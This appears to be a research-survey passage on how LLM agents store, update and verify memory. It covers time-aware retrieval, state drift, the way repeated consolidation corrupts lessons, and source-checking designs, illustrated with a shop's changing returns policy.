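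The results of Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that weight updates are better suited to teaching the habit of checking. GRPO alone raised average success by about eight points, less than any of their ways of replaying past attempts in the context. In office tasks where agents call the functions of various apps, agents with replay alone had nearly stopped reading the documentation. After GRPO was added to replay, they still didn't need the documentation, but they more often read the data back after their last change. In one task, splitting an electricity bill among roommates, the share of attempts with such a check rose from 6% to 44%, and all sixteen attempts passed instead of ten.

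Keeping lessons in context also tends to work sooner than training them into the weights. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) reports that a small model with its lessons in context had success rates of 23.3% and 12% on two physics-puzzle tasks, compared with 20% and 6% for GRPO training after the same number of interactions. GRPO needed 3.2 and 1.5 times as many interactions to catch up. These lessons were strategies for solving puzzles, though, and a returns policy is even less suited to trial and error.

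### Adding dates to retrieval

Chronos leaves the weights alone and tries to make retrieval aware of time. The model first extracts from the question the people or things it mentions and the period it asks about. For each of them, the system retrieves facts and scores them by

$$\text{score} = 0.75\,\text{sim} + 0.25\,e^{-\Delta/180},$$

where sim is the similarity of the embeddings and $\Delta$ is the number of days between the fact's date and the period in question, or zero if the date falls inside it. Next, the system puts the retrieved facts in chronological order. The model adds events it remembers from training, and can then either search once more or supply further facts itself. It answers from two arrangements of the result: an overall timeline and a separate history for each person or thing.

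Suppose the shop's 30-day return policy is dated 4 March, its 14-day policy is dated 15 June, and a customer asks on 10 July how long she has. The March policy is 128 days old and gets a time score of 0.49. The June policy is 25 days old and gets 0.87. After weighting, the newer policy is ahead by about 0.095. The older one still ranks first if its similarity to the question is more than 0.13 higher. This could happen if the March page is headed "How long do I have to return something?" and the June document is a terse amendment notice.

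The formula does worse if someone asks which period applied on 10 June. The March policy was in force but scores 0.58 because it began 98 days earlier, while the June policy, which was still five days away, scores 0.97. One of the benchmark's own questions has the same problem. Elon Musk was the richest person on 20 August 2025, but he had gained that position 438 days earlier, so the fact gets a time score of 0.09. Larry Ellison briefly became the richest 21 days after 20 August, and that fact gets 0.89. A fact's date marks the start of a state that lasts until the next change, but the formula treats it as the date of a single event. The timeline can correct this if retrieval returns both facts.

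With GPT-4o, Chronos correctly answered 96% of the single-fact questions, 67% of those about one subject over time and 71% of those about several subjects. ReAct-style retrieval scored 93%, 56% and 46%. Removing the dates from the scoring lowered Chronos's score on the questions about several subjects by 12 points, and removing the separate histories lowered it by 20. Some of its lead over plain retrieval probably comes from fetching more facts. Plain retrieval stops at four, which may be too few when a subject has up to seven. Chronos fetches up to four for each person or thing in the question.

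Chronos's recovery on historical questions is less reassuring. With GPT-4o, it scored 64% on them, but only 6% without the step in which the model adds events from its weights, so the answers about 2014 don't come from retrieved facts. The model writes the added events in the same format as the retrieved ones, with a date, and the final prompt presents both as evidence. The timeline doesn't mark which events have a source, so if the model is wrong about who was richest in 2014, the prompt will present that error as evidence too.

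### Choosing between sources

Similarity and dates aren't enough to decide which document to follow. Suppose a visitor to the shop's forum writes on 1 July that returns are fine for 60 days. This is the newest text and it addresses the question directly, but the visitor has no authority over the policy. A more careful selection would first keep only documents from whoever decides the matter, then drop any version not in force on the relevant date, and take the latest of those that remain. For a kettle bought on 20 June, this leaves the June policy, which allows returns for 14 days.

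The policy that applies may also depend on either the order date or the return date. Another customer bought a toaster on 10 June and wants to return it on 5 July, after 25 days. If the June policy covers only orders placed from 15 June onward, the March policy still applies and she can return it. If the June policy covers every return from 15 June onward, she is too late. The answer depends on a clause in the newer document and on the text of the older one, so the shop has to keep both, with the dates they took effect. The date in the agent's note, "read 4 March", records only when the agent read the policy. A model edited to give the limit as 14 days has lost the earlier version, and so has a document store that replaces a page whenever it changes.

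A retrieved document can also contradict what the model learned in training. Most current questions in Liu and colleagues' benchmark concern facts that contradict the model's training or are missing from it, and the models mostly followed the retrieved text. GPT-4o's score on single-fact questions rose from 15% to 87% with plain retrieval. On the commonsense questions it scored 65% with retrieval and 67% without, although the stored facts were about company appointments and football transfers, which don't help with questions such as which star is the brightest in the sky. GPT-4o seems to have used its training despite the instruction when the retrieved facts were off topic and the possible answers were in the prompt. It failed on historical questions, where the retrieved facts were about the right subject but from the wrong years. Exact-match scoring doesn't show whether it named the wrong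 person or declined to answer.

That store contained no deliberately false facts. GPT-4o got the right answer for 2025 because it accepted the retrieved text, so it would presumably also repeat a policy page in which a typing error had turned 14 days into 140. Outdated text is a problem too. Liu and colleagues cite HoH, a 2025 benchmark by Ouyang and colleagues, in which it caused trouble both when systems searched for documents and when they wrote answers from them. Telling the model to trust retrieved text over its memory therefore helps only to the extent that the documents are reliable, but telling it to trust its memory would bring back the pre-2024 answers.

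### The current fact in the context, the old one in the answer

Suppose the agent has found the June policy and has it in context, but still tells the customer she has 30 days. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this state drift in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, meaning that the agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version of the relevant information even though that information is available. Despite the name, the error doesn't have to develop gradually, and a single answer like this one counts as state drift.

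One test of state drift used a version of the LongMemEval benchmark that always includes the needed conversations in the prompt, so that retrieval would not affect the results. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Two language models acting as judges agreed that 16 of these failures (44%) were state drift, which is about 5% of all the questions. In MemoryArena, where agents carry out connected tasks over several sessions, the judges classified 63.5% of failures in shopping, 38.5% in search and 19% in travel planning as state drift.

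The label covers more than outdated facts. In the case Fan and colleagues examine most closely, a user has three fish tanks, including one she set up for a friend's child and mentioned only once. She asks how many she has, including that one, and the model's answer is two, even though no fact had changed. Of the 16 confirmed cases, only two came from questions designed around an update, while ten came from questions that combine several sessions.

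The judges' labels are also uncertain. DeepSeek-V4 labelled 64% of the 36 failures as drift, and GPT-4o labelled 56%. They agreed on 69% of the cases, a kappa of 0.37 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Two people also labelled 12 cases. One found drift in one case and the other in three, while the judge had found it in six. These 12 cases are not typical, because Fan and colleagues deliberately included many disputed ones, but both people found less drift than the judge. Fan and colleagues treat their drift rates as upper limits. The rates for MemoryArena are less certain than those for LongMemEval, because only the LongMemEval labels required agreement between judges from two model families.

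They then built StateMemBench, a set of 234 conversations generated by a small program. The program computes both the right answer and the answer that results from missing the update, so no judge has to guess what went wrong. In one conversation, a shopper wants 10 snack packs a week and works out that two weeks need 20. Later she cuts the weekly number to 7 and asks for the two-week total. The right answer is 14, and 20 counts as drift. Other conversations test the opposite mistake, which is changing a value because of a later remark that has no authority to change it, much like the forum post about 60 days. Most systems do well on those, but that result is less impressive if a system also keeps the old value when the change is genuine.

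With the whole conversation in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 15% of the questions correctly and gave the drift answer to 64%. Except for conversations with a misleading later remark, Fan and colleagues kept only those in which a weaker model fell for the trap in at least three of five tries, so these rates should not be expected in ordinary use.

#### Two remedies

Fan and colleagues' first remedy, StateMem, tracks which facts are currently in force. After every turn, a language model adds new facts, marks replaced ones as superseded and records which facts depend on which. When the returns period changes, a program flags the kettle's return deadline for recalculation. StateMem keeps superseded facts for inspection but doesn't show them to the model when it answers. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score to 36% and lowered its rate of drift answers to 49%. Most of the gain came from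 marking facts as superseded. The flags for dependent facts didn't improve the overall score, which was 37% without them.

The second remedy is a prompt that needs no store of its own. The model receives the transcript and whatever an existing memory system retrieved, and must trace the history of each relevant value in at most 250 words before answering. Under the prompt's rules, later values replace earlier ones, a standing rule outweighs a one-off exception, the model should recalculate totals instead of quoting them, and a fact stays valid until it expires or something explicitly replaces it. On 60 StateMemBench conversations, the prompt raised the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the memory system Mem0 from 28% to 72%. A control prompt of the same length, with the transcript but without the rules, reached 57%, so much of the improvement came from rereading the transcript and taking notes.

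Both remedies have some advantage here, because Fan and colleagues wrote their rules with these kinds of failure in mind. On LongMemEval, which other researchers built, the rules changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by between −5 and +5 points compared with the control. They raised the smaller Qwen-3.5-9B's score by 12 to 25 points.

The prompt also beat StateMem. On the same 60 conversations with Qwen, StateMem answered 28% correctly, while the prompt reached at least 57% with every memory system Fan and colleagues tried. A model apparently does better when it can reread the original conversation than when it gets a maintained list of facts, at least while the conversation fits in its context.

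## How text memory loses its facts when it is rewritten

After a few months of work, an agent has more past conversations than its context can hold. Most memory systems deal with this by consolidating what they store, as the shop's agent did when it turned its note on returns into a general lesson.

Consolidation saves space and should also make experience easier to reuse. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that the record of an episode mixes reusable decisions with temporary file paths, one-off identifiers and long tool outputs. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents distil such records into facts and skills. To do this, a model has to decide which details matter, usually before anyone knows what the next task will be.

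### How agents write and update their lessons

Memory systems differ in what they write down and in how much of the old text an update can change. ExpeL extracts general insights from a set of training tasks and gives them to the agent along with similar past episodes. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) writes workflows, which are templates with blanks. One of its workflows for a shopping site is to search for the product type with the required colour, size and price limit, open the best match, select the options and buy.

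Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites a single document after every episode. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) instead keeps a list of short points under headings. After an episode, one model call proposes new points, a second determines what to add or change, and a program merges points with very similar embeddings. ACE makes small updates because models had replaced detailed notes with brief generalities when asked to rewrite everything.

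These methods can update the memory after every task or every few tasks, so the memory an agent uses in July may have been updated hundreds of times since March.

### Good records, bad memory

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested what these updates do to a memory when the records going into it are good. They compared two ways of consolidating the same records $x_1, \ldots, x_n$. In one-pass consolidation, the model reads them all together and writes the memory once:

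$$m = U(\varnothing, \{x_1, \ldots, x_n\}).$$

In streamed consolidation, it reads one record or a small batch at a time and updates what it wrote before:

$$m_t = U(m_{t-1}, x_t).$$

Unless someone feeds the first record back into the model, its details can reach the final streamed memory only if they survive every update in between.

Their cleanest test used ARC-AGI Stream, a set of puzzles in which the agent sees pairs of coloured grids and writes a Python function that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Each puzzle combines a way of choosing objects, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with an operation, such as recolouring them. The puzzles fall into six families, one for each way of choosing objects. A program generates the puzzles and their correct solutions.

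Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 these solutions at every consolidation step. When an agent learns from its own attempts, a bad lesson may come from a bad attempt. Here every solution was correct and both schedules used the same ones, so any difference between the resulting memories must come from how the model consolidated the solutions.

The first run used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. After ten rounds of streamed consolidation of their correct solutions, it solved only 10. With a one-pass memory, it still solved 18. According to the body of the paper, GPT-5.4 still solved about 54% of the puzzles after streamed consolidation and failed on about 46%. The abstract mistakenly gives 54% as the failure rate.

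The contrast was smaller when the experiment was repeated ten times, with the one-pass memory averaging 70% and the streamed memory 55.8%. Some decline from the original 100% was to be expected, because Zhang and colleagues had picked puzzles that GPT-5.4 happened to solve, and it doesn't solve the same puzzles every time.

A larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 solved without memory in at least half of ten runs, gives a better estimate of the loss. The model's average accuracy on them was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten rounds. Choosing puzzles this way may have inflated the first figure, but it can't explain the 17-point drop between the first round and the tenth. The model saw correct solutions to the same puzzles again in every round, so it had repeated chances to repair its lessons.

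After the first round, GPT-5.4 failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs. Given the average of 55.1%, it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The memory was therefore already helping with most puzzles and preventing the model from solving the rest, even though the average had changed little. After ten rounds, the model failed 13 puzzles in all ten runs and solved the other 20 only about 64% of the time.

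Prompt length explains little of the loss. Padding the prompt with unrelated puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than four points. Improving the instructions with an automatic prompt optimiser had a larger effect, raising the score with the ten-round memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The optimised prompt tells the model to treat stored strategies as tentative hints and ignore any that conflict with its own reasoning.

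The problem also occurs outside grid puzzles. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent with AWM completed 64% of its purchases correctly when its memory came from 8 examples, but only 20% when it came from 128, the same score as the agent without memory.

#### Agents in charge of their own memory

A capable agent might do better if it could decide for itself what to rewrite. Zhang and colleagues let four models inspect, revise and delete their notes in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. The table shows accuracy on 50 puzzles.

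| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its no-memory score, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each finished ten points below theirs, and GLM 5.2 ended where it had started. The claim in the paper's caption that every model fell to its no-memory score or below is therefore wrong for Claude Sonnet 5.

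Accuracy appears to fall more when measured from the best score than in these comparisons, partly because the highest of several scores would tend to be above the last even if accuracy only fluctuated. GPT-5.5's 12-point drop is six puzzles, which could largely be chance. The 22-point drops of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to explain by chance.

In a comparison of seven published memory systems, every system finished below its best score in at least one setting. A final score can't be higher than the best one, so a test like this will nearly always find some decline. But a few of the drops were very large. With GPT-5.4-mini, ACE lost 50 points on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, such as those for email, payments and shopping.

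### How correct records become bad lessons

All of these scores count solved tasks, so they don't show how many stored statements were false. A true statement can also lower the score if the agent applies it to the wrong task. Zhang and colleagues therefore also read the memories and found three recurring problems.

#### Wrong grouping

Before a model can write a lesson from several episodes, it has to decide which ones belong together. In one run, GPT-5.4 went through the 19 puzzles ten times and ended up with a single strategy for all six families, which was to find the largest frame, keep only the objects inside it and hollow them out. Zhang and colleagues then gave it a new puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour. Its function worked on all ten test grids without memory, but with the memory it looked for a frame, hollowed out what was left and got all ten wrong.

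GPT-5.4 can distinguish the six puzzle families. When it was allowed to keep whole records instead of lessons, it eventually collected a set covering all six, though this took 71 steps and 568 examples. But it often merged different families when it had to consolidate eight new puzzles at every step.

Merging can also produce a rule that fits no puzzle. Under one entry about frames, the agent had to look outside the frame for an object with the same shape as one inside, then mark the centre of the inner object with the outer object's colour. The model confabulated this rule by combining a step from the frame puzzles with steps from two other puzzle families, even though it had only correct solutions to work from.

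#### Lost conditions

A lesson usually holds only under certain conditions, and these are easy to drop because they often look like incidental detail. Suppose the shop's 14-day limit covers only orders placed from 15 June onward, so older orders keep the 30-day period. In July the agent handles several late returns and records each one accurately:

- Kettle ordered 20 June, return requested after 20 days. Refused, because orders from 15 June onward have 14 days.
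- Lamp ordered 22 June, return requested after 16 days. Refused for the same reason.

In the first consolidation, the agent writes "For orders from 15 June onward, refuse returns after 14 days." The next day it merges this with more refusals, all for recent orders. Since every order meets the date condition, the condition seems redundant, and the agent shortens the lesson to "Refuse returns after 14 days." The next customer ordered a blender on 14 June and wants to return it on 12 July, after 28 days. She is entitled to a refund, but the agent refuses it.

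Every record behind this lesson is true, and the agent handled all of those customers correctly. The error appears only when an older order comes in. Even then, the agent may not notice the mistake, because a refusal looks the same whether or not it was justified.

The memories that Zhang and colleagues published contain similar losses. One experiment used ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does tasks such as cooling a mug or examining a book under a lamp. GPT-5.4 wrote ten initial lessons, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then updated them 200 times. By the end, 21 of the 38 entries included the advice to "always illuminate targets with the desklamp", although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved a lamp. The memory had also lost the useful lesson that an agent can cool an object with the fridge, or clean it at the sink, without putting it inside first.

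An agent built on Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of the 48 tasks with the original ten lessons, 22 after the 200 updates, and 19 without memory. GPT-5-nano's limited ability probably explains part of the drop, but some deployments leave routine memory updates to a cheaper model.

A missing condition can also keep an agent from finishing. One AWM workflow for WebShop had the agent go to the next page of results until a suitable product appeared, without specifying what counts as suitable or when to give up. Removing only this workflow of the eight raised GPT-5.4-mini's successful purchases from 7 to 14 out of 50 and reduced the number of pages it clicked through from 421 to 181.

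#### Overfitting

The opposite problem appears when the agent repeatedly sees the same kind of task. Its lessons then keep details that don't matter. In ALFWorld, an ACE memory listed heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet as the general procedure for heated objects. Other tasks of the same type involve putting different objects on a countertop, shelf or side table.

Zhang and colleagues reproduced the effect by repeatedly giving puzzles from a single family to GPT-5.4. The model's accuracy stayed stable on exact repeats but collapsed on simple variations. A test that includes puzzles the model has already seen would therefore overstate how well the memory works.

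A model can draw overly general lessons even from narrow input. When GPT-5-mini rewrote its memory of one puzzle 50 times, the instruction to find the object with the "max size" became one to find the maximum of some "numeric attribute", even though the puzzle always depended on size.

#### Lessons from failed attempts

Showing a model its failed attempts can also add false lessons to its memory. In one run, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 its failed attempts along with the successful ones, hoping it would remove bad lessons, but it wrote new ones. Two of its five final strategies described a rule for moving strokes inside letter-like shapes, which no puzzle in the run had. Zhang and colleagues traced the idea to a recurring line in the failed code that erased the leftmost cell of a row. The model treated that line as evidence of how the puzzles worked, even though the failed attempts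 were labeled as failures.

### Which part of an update does the damage

A streamed update carries three risks. The model may lose information when it first turns a record into a lesson. Its older lessons may bias what it writes about the new record, and it may damage those lessons while editing them. To separate these risks, Zhang and colleagues streamed the same 400 puzzles to GPT-5.4 one at a time and restricted what an update could see or change. They then tested the resulting memories on new puzzles from the same families.

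| What an update may do | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons (the default) | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Without memory, GPT-5.4 scored 38.6%. The default method therefore kept a small benefit in this test, while the raw records nearly doubled its score.

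The harm from rewriting lessons is clearest in the add-and-delete version, which differs from the default only in that the model can't rewrite a lesson, and which scored 20.8 points higher. The version that can only add lessons gained just 6.8 points, probably because it can't delete bad ones. This smaller gain could be chance, since the default's score had a standard deviation of 6.8 points over ten runs and Zhang and colleagues don't report one for the restricted versions.

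Hiding the old lessons raised accuracy from 50% to 70%, about as much as banning edits did. A model that can see an earlier mistake may write the next lesson to fit it. But old lessons also help a model avoid repeating itself and see where new material belongs. When Zhang and colleagues processed eight puzzles per update, hiding the old lessons no longer helped, and the memory grew to almost five times as many entries, overflowing the model's context before the run ended.

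The loss from writing the first lesson may be smaller than it appears in the table. The agent scored 76.6% with records that contain the solutions as Python code, which it can adapt directly. With raw records in ordinary language, it scored 70.4%, almost the same as with lessons written while the old ones were hidden. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from turning code into words.

Frequent rewriting can lose a fact even if each rewrite is careful. Suppose a rewrite keeps a particular condition with probability $q$, independently of earlier rewrites. The condition then survives $k$ rewrites with probability $q^k$. Working through 400 puzzles in batches of 1, 8 and 32 takes about 400, 50 and 13 rewrites, so for $q = 0.99$ the condition survives with probability of about 2%, 61% and 88%. GPT-5.4's measured accuracy with those batch sizes was 43.2%, 47.8% and 59%. The scores rise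 as the number of rewrites falls, although real rewrites aren't independent and larger batches also give the model more puzzles to compare.

### The case for keeping the records

Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping raw records as evidence and consolidating only selectively. The most obvious advantage is that a bad lesson can then be corrected. If the shop's agent keeps its July records, an employee who hears about the blender can look them up, see that every order behind the lesson was placed on or after 15 June, and restore the condition. Without those records, the employee couldn't tell from the lesson "Refuse returns after 14 days" that it ever had an exception.

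Records also work well when they serve as the memory themselves. On ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini either a log of past episodes or the lessons that other methods had drawn from the same experience. Over four repetitions, the model averaged 91.1% with the log, 75.3% with lessons from ACE, 69.1% with those from AWM, 57.1% with those from Dynamic Cheatsheet, and 51.6% with no memory.

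A model had already summarised each episode in these logs once, so the comparison is between separate summaries of single episodes and lessons that combine several. The logs didn't always work better, either. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% on AppWorld with ACE, 66% with the full log and 68% with no memory.

An agent that can choose between keeping records and writing lessons doesn't necessarily choose well. The paper's abstract reports that this choice doubled accuracy compared with compulsory consolidation. In the ten-run repetitions, however, agents with a choice scored higher than those without one only when there was one puzzle per update (49% against 43.2%). They scored lower with eight puzzles per update (39.8% against 47.8%) and with 32 (55.4% against 59%). When Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts of such an agent's memory separately, the records alone gave nearly all the benefit,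 and the lessons alone never beat having no memory.

The main objection to raw records, which Zhang and colleagues accept, is that they grow without limit. An agent that puts its entire history into its context has to process it all at every step and eventually runs out of room. Retrieving only a few records for each task avoids this, but many of them may be near-copies. If a hundred customers have asked about the 14-day limit, the search may return five of those conversations and miss the one about an older order. With only raw records, the agent also has to work out the general pattern every time.

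One compromise is to give the agent past episodes alongside its insights, as ExpeL does. The insights can then be short because the episodes still record what happened. *Use and Disuse* (2026) proposes a consolidation prompt that has the model retell past work in less and less detail but forbids it to shorten anything already stored as knowledge. For the shop, the conversation about the kettle could shrink to a line while the policy kept its starting date. This works only if the model recognises the date as part of the knowledge and obeys the instruction every time.

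### How much a deployed agent should keep

IBM's experience with altk-evolve, an open-source memory library it uses in its own products, gives some idea of how many lessons are worth keeping. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), who helped develop the library, describe how it works and how it performed on AppWorld in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* Most of their results come from single runs.

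After each practice episode, a model writes one to three short lessons. The benchmark's own grader determines whether the episode counts as a success or a failure, so the agent can't simply declare that it succeeded. A program then groups similar lessons, and the model merges two of them only if following one would amount to following the other. Each resulting guideline $g$ carries a support count $s_g$, the number of lessons it replaced. The program checks that no lesson has dropped out:

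$$\sum_g s_g = n,$$

where $n$ is the number of original lessons. Any lesson the model overlooks stays in the memory word for word.

For the model DeepSeek-V3.2, 147 episodes produced 290 lessons, which consolidation reduced to 191 guidelines. Of these, 144 came from a single lesson each. The count guarantees that the program has accounted for every lesson, but it doesn't show whether a merged guideline keeps all the conditions from the original lessons.

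Jayaram and colleagues first asked the model for a small set of highly relevant rules, and it wrote twelve that read well. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of 168 test tasks without memory, 82.7% with the twelve rules, and 89.3% with all 191 guidelines.

They conclude that most of the value is in lessons that came up only once, but an intermediate result suggests that more of it is in lessons that recurred. With only the 47 guidelines that had at least two lessons behind them, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 85.7%. These 47 therefore account for about ten of the sixteen extra tasks it completed, and the 144 one-off lessons for about six. The one-off lessons also account for most of the added tokens, since the smaller set increased tokens per task by 27% and the full set by 78%.

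A difference of six tasks is barely more than the noise. Jayaram and colleagues treat differences under about five tasks as meaningless, because about 32 of the 168 outcomes changed between identical runs of DeepSeek-V3.2. Their tests of IBM's assistant CUGA with the model GLM-5.3-Flash provide stronger evidence for keeping the full set. Over two runs per setting, CUGA averaged 87.8% without memory, 88.4% with 29 well-supported guidelines and 93.2% with all 164.

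A weaker model, the open gpt-oss-120b, did best with only some of its guidelines. It completed 55.4% of the tasks with about 29 selected for each task, compared with 51.2% with all 199 and 39.9% without memory. Jayaram and colleagues compared these settings on the test tasks themselves, which favours whichever setting happened to do best. Still, the result is a good reason to store every lesson and show a weaker model only a few, because deleted lessons can't be given to a stronger model later.

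These results don't contradict Zhang and colleagues' findings. IBM's library consolidated a fixed set of practice episodes before the test, merged only close matches and left about half of DeepSeek-V3.2's lessons unchanged. The study doesn't show how the 191 guidelines would hold up after hundreds of further updates.

#### When many lessons agree on a mistake

Even careful merging can't correct an error that the original lessons share. Several of the agent's lessons about services that return long lists one page at a time were merged into a well-supported guideline to keep requesting pages until one has fewer items than the page limit. This works if the agent knows the limit. The agent assumed it was 20, but the service's default was 5, so it mistook the first page of five items for the last and missed the rest.

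As a result, the agent failed a task that it had completed without memory. Jayaram and colleagues rewrote the guideline by hand, telling the agent to set the limit itself and continue until a page comes back empty. The agent then passed the task, and its success rate on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73%.

The support count did not reveal the error because it measures how often a lesson was written, and the same model wrote every lesson. If that model tends to assume a limit of 20, ten lessons that repeat the assumption are hardly better evidence than one. Checking the service's documentation once would provide better evidence than all ten.

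A lesson's vote count can also become misleading when its text changes. Zhang and colleagues found an ExpeL insight with 99 votes that had begun as specific advice about examining one object with another, such as a lamp. After 200 updates it told the agent to prioritise actions that advance its current goal, which applies to almost any task and is too general to help. The insight had kept the votes for its earlier versions through each rewrite. Checking whether such a lesson deserves its votes requires tracing it back to the episodes it came from. IBM's library had trouble with this twice, once when consolidation silently dropped the support counts and once when it double-counted some lessons.

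## Checking a memory against its source before storing it

IBM's developers found the false guideline about page limits only after several lessons had repeated the mistake and the agent had failed a task because of it. An agent can catch some errors earlier by comparing each statement with the conversation or document it came from before storing it. At that point that source is still available, and no later lesson depends on the statement.

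### From a record to a stored statement

Suppose the shop's agent opens a notice that reads "For orders placed from 15 June, returns are accepted within 14 days." A careful system saves the notice itself before extracting anything from it. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a memory system that stores the source text first and never alters it, although a user can have it erased. The system treats anything a model derives from the text as a belief, which it may later revise or delete. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026), a paper from the developer of a competing product, reports that Memobase deletes raw messages after processing them, so nobody can go back and correct a fact that it extracted wrongly.

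Next, a language model extracts a statement such as "the returns period is 14 days", and the system attaches the passage it came from. MemIR, a design that Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, makes this link compulsory. It stores verbatim passages (spans) separately from search cues, such as names and dates, and from claims, the only entries that the agent may treat as facts. Every claim or cue $x$ must satisfy

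$$\varnothing \neq \mathrm{sup}(x) \subseteq \mathcal{S},$$

where $\mathrm{sup}(x)$ is the set of spans attached to $x$ and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all stored spans. In other words, every claim needs at least one passage from the record behind it.

The formula doesn't test whether the passage supports the claim. The agent could write "all orders can be returned within 14 days" and link it to the June notice, which supplied the number but covers only newer orders. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, likewise distinguish information that influences an agent's conclusion from evidence that supports it. The system therefore has to compare the statement with the passage, and designs differ in how they do this.

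Eywa requires certain details, including dates, amounts, names and web addresses, to match the source exactly. This would catch a 14 that had become 140. MemTxn, by Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTxn*, applies a similar rule to every word of the new value. The writer must quote a passage $e$ that occurs in the source, and the words of the value $v$ must appear in that passage in the same order:

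$$T(v) \preceq T(e).$$

Here $T$ turns a text into a list of words, and $\preceq$ means that you can get the first list by deleting words from the second. In one of the paper's examples, the writer negates a shop's returns policy using only words from the source. A check that counts shared words gives the altered policy a perfect score, but MemTxn rejects it because its words are in a different order from the source.

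MemTxn's rule needs no language model and always gives the same result for the same input. But it would reject "two weeks" if the notice has "14 days". And because the formula allows deletions, it would accept "returns are accepted for opened cosmetics" from a page that reads "returns are not accepted for opened cosmetics".

ConsistencyGate can handle rewording because a language model does the checking. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, ask the model to rate from 0 to 1 how strongly the context $c$ supports a statement $m$. They repeat the question five times and store the statement if the average is at least 0.7:

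$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} s_k(m,c) \geq 0.7.$$

Repeating the rating adds little because all five ratings come from the same model and share its blind spots. In the paper's tests, the proportion of stored statements that were correct rose by at most two points when the number of ratings increased from one to ten.

ConsistencyGate and MemTxn either admit a statement or reject it. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes a system, P-Mem, that can instead store a statement as uncertain. If two messages name different rooms for a meeting and nothing indicates which is right, P-Mem keeps both. It continues to show the earlier room, flagged as contested, until a later message resolves the conflict.

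### Marking a fact as no longer current

When the returns period changes, a system also has to decide what to do with the old one. Zhu and Wu report that Mem0, a widely used memory product, overwrites or deletes it, and Qin and Lu report the same. If the update was a mistake, the memory no longer holds the earlier value.

MemTxn adds a new version and links it to the previous one, which it marks as superseded. When versions conflict, it uses the one with the latest date. Before an update, it can also save a list of the versions currently in use, then restore that list if a fault corrupts the memory.

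P-Mem also marks values that have gone out of date as superseded and values that were wrong from the start as contradicted. For the shop, the 30-day period is superseded and may still apply to a customer who ordered in May. If the agent had misread the June notice as allowing 140 days, that value would be contradicted and would never have applied to anyone. P-Mem can also undo an update. In Qin and Lu's example, a client's budget goes from \$30,000 to \$50,000, and a week later the user says the second figure was an error. P-Mem marks the \$50,000 as revoked and follows the link back to the \$30,000 it had replaced.

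A language model chooses which of these operations to apply, and P-Mem treats the value the agent received last as the newest. An agent that found an old copy of the March policy in August could therefore restore the 30-day period. The model also has to recognise that "returns period" and "return window" mean the same thing. In one test, the extractor created 346 entries for 239 attributes before P-Mem merged the duplicates.

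ConsistencyGate has a different problem with updates. In Zhang and Li's tests on real conversations, it compared each new statement with what was already in memory. Used this way, it might reject the new 14-day period for contradicting the stored 30-day one.

### What the developers' own tests show

The developers of these systems report good results, but mostly for how well an agent answers questions. On LoCoMo, a benchmark built on ten long conversations, Joshi reports 90.2% for Eywa, and Zhu and Wu report 93.6% for their system. On BEAM-100K, which uses longer histories, Jin and colleagues report an average of 48.3% for MemIR and 40.7% for the next-best system. Qin and Lu report that P-Mem's accuracy on LongMemEval was 52.6%, about the same as the strongest alternative's 50.8%, but that removing superseded material cut outdated answers to questions about changed facts from 19.4% to 10.9%.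 None of these scores measures the proportion of stored statements that their sources support.

Zhang and Li did test the admission decision itself. They took facts from LoCoMo and made a false version of each by changing one detail, so that "Caroline moved from Sweden 4 years ago" became "Caroline moved from Germany 4 years ago". With Qwen2.5-32B, ConsistencyGate reduced the share of false statements from 50% of those it was given to 34.1% of those it stored, but it also rejected 42% of the correct ones. There were 50 statements of each kind, so it stored 29 correct and 15 false ones. On a second set, taken from conversations where people state facts about themselves more directly, the same calculation gives 38 of 41 correct statements and 22 of 41 false ones.

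Zhang and Li say the gate rejected LoCoMo facts because the conversations often only imply a fact or spread it over many turns. That explanation is puzzling, because the test had already put the correct facts into the memory that the gate consulted. On short synthetic texts, the gate kept every correct statement and only 1.2% of what it stored was false, but Zhang and Li treat this performance as an upper bound.

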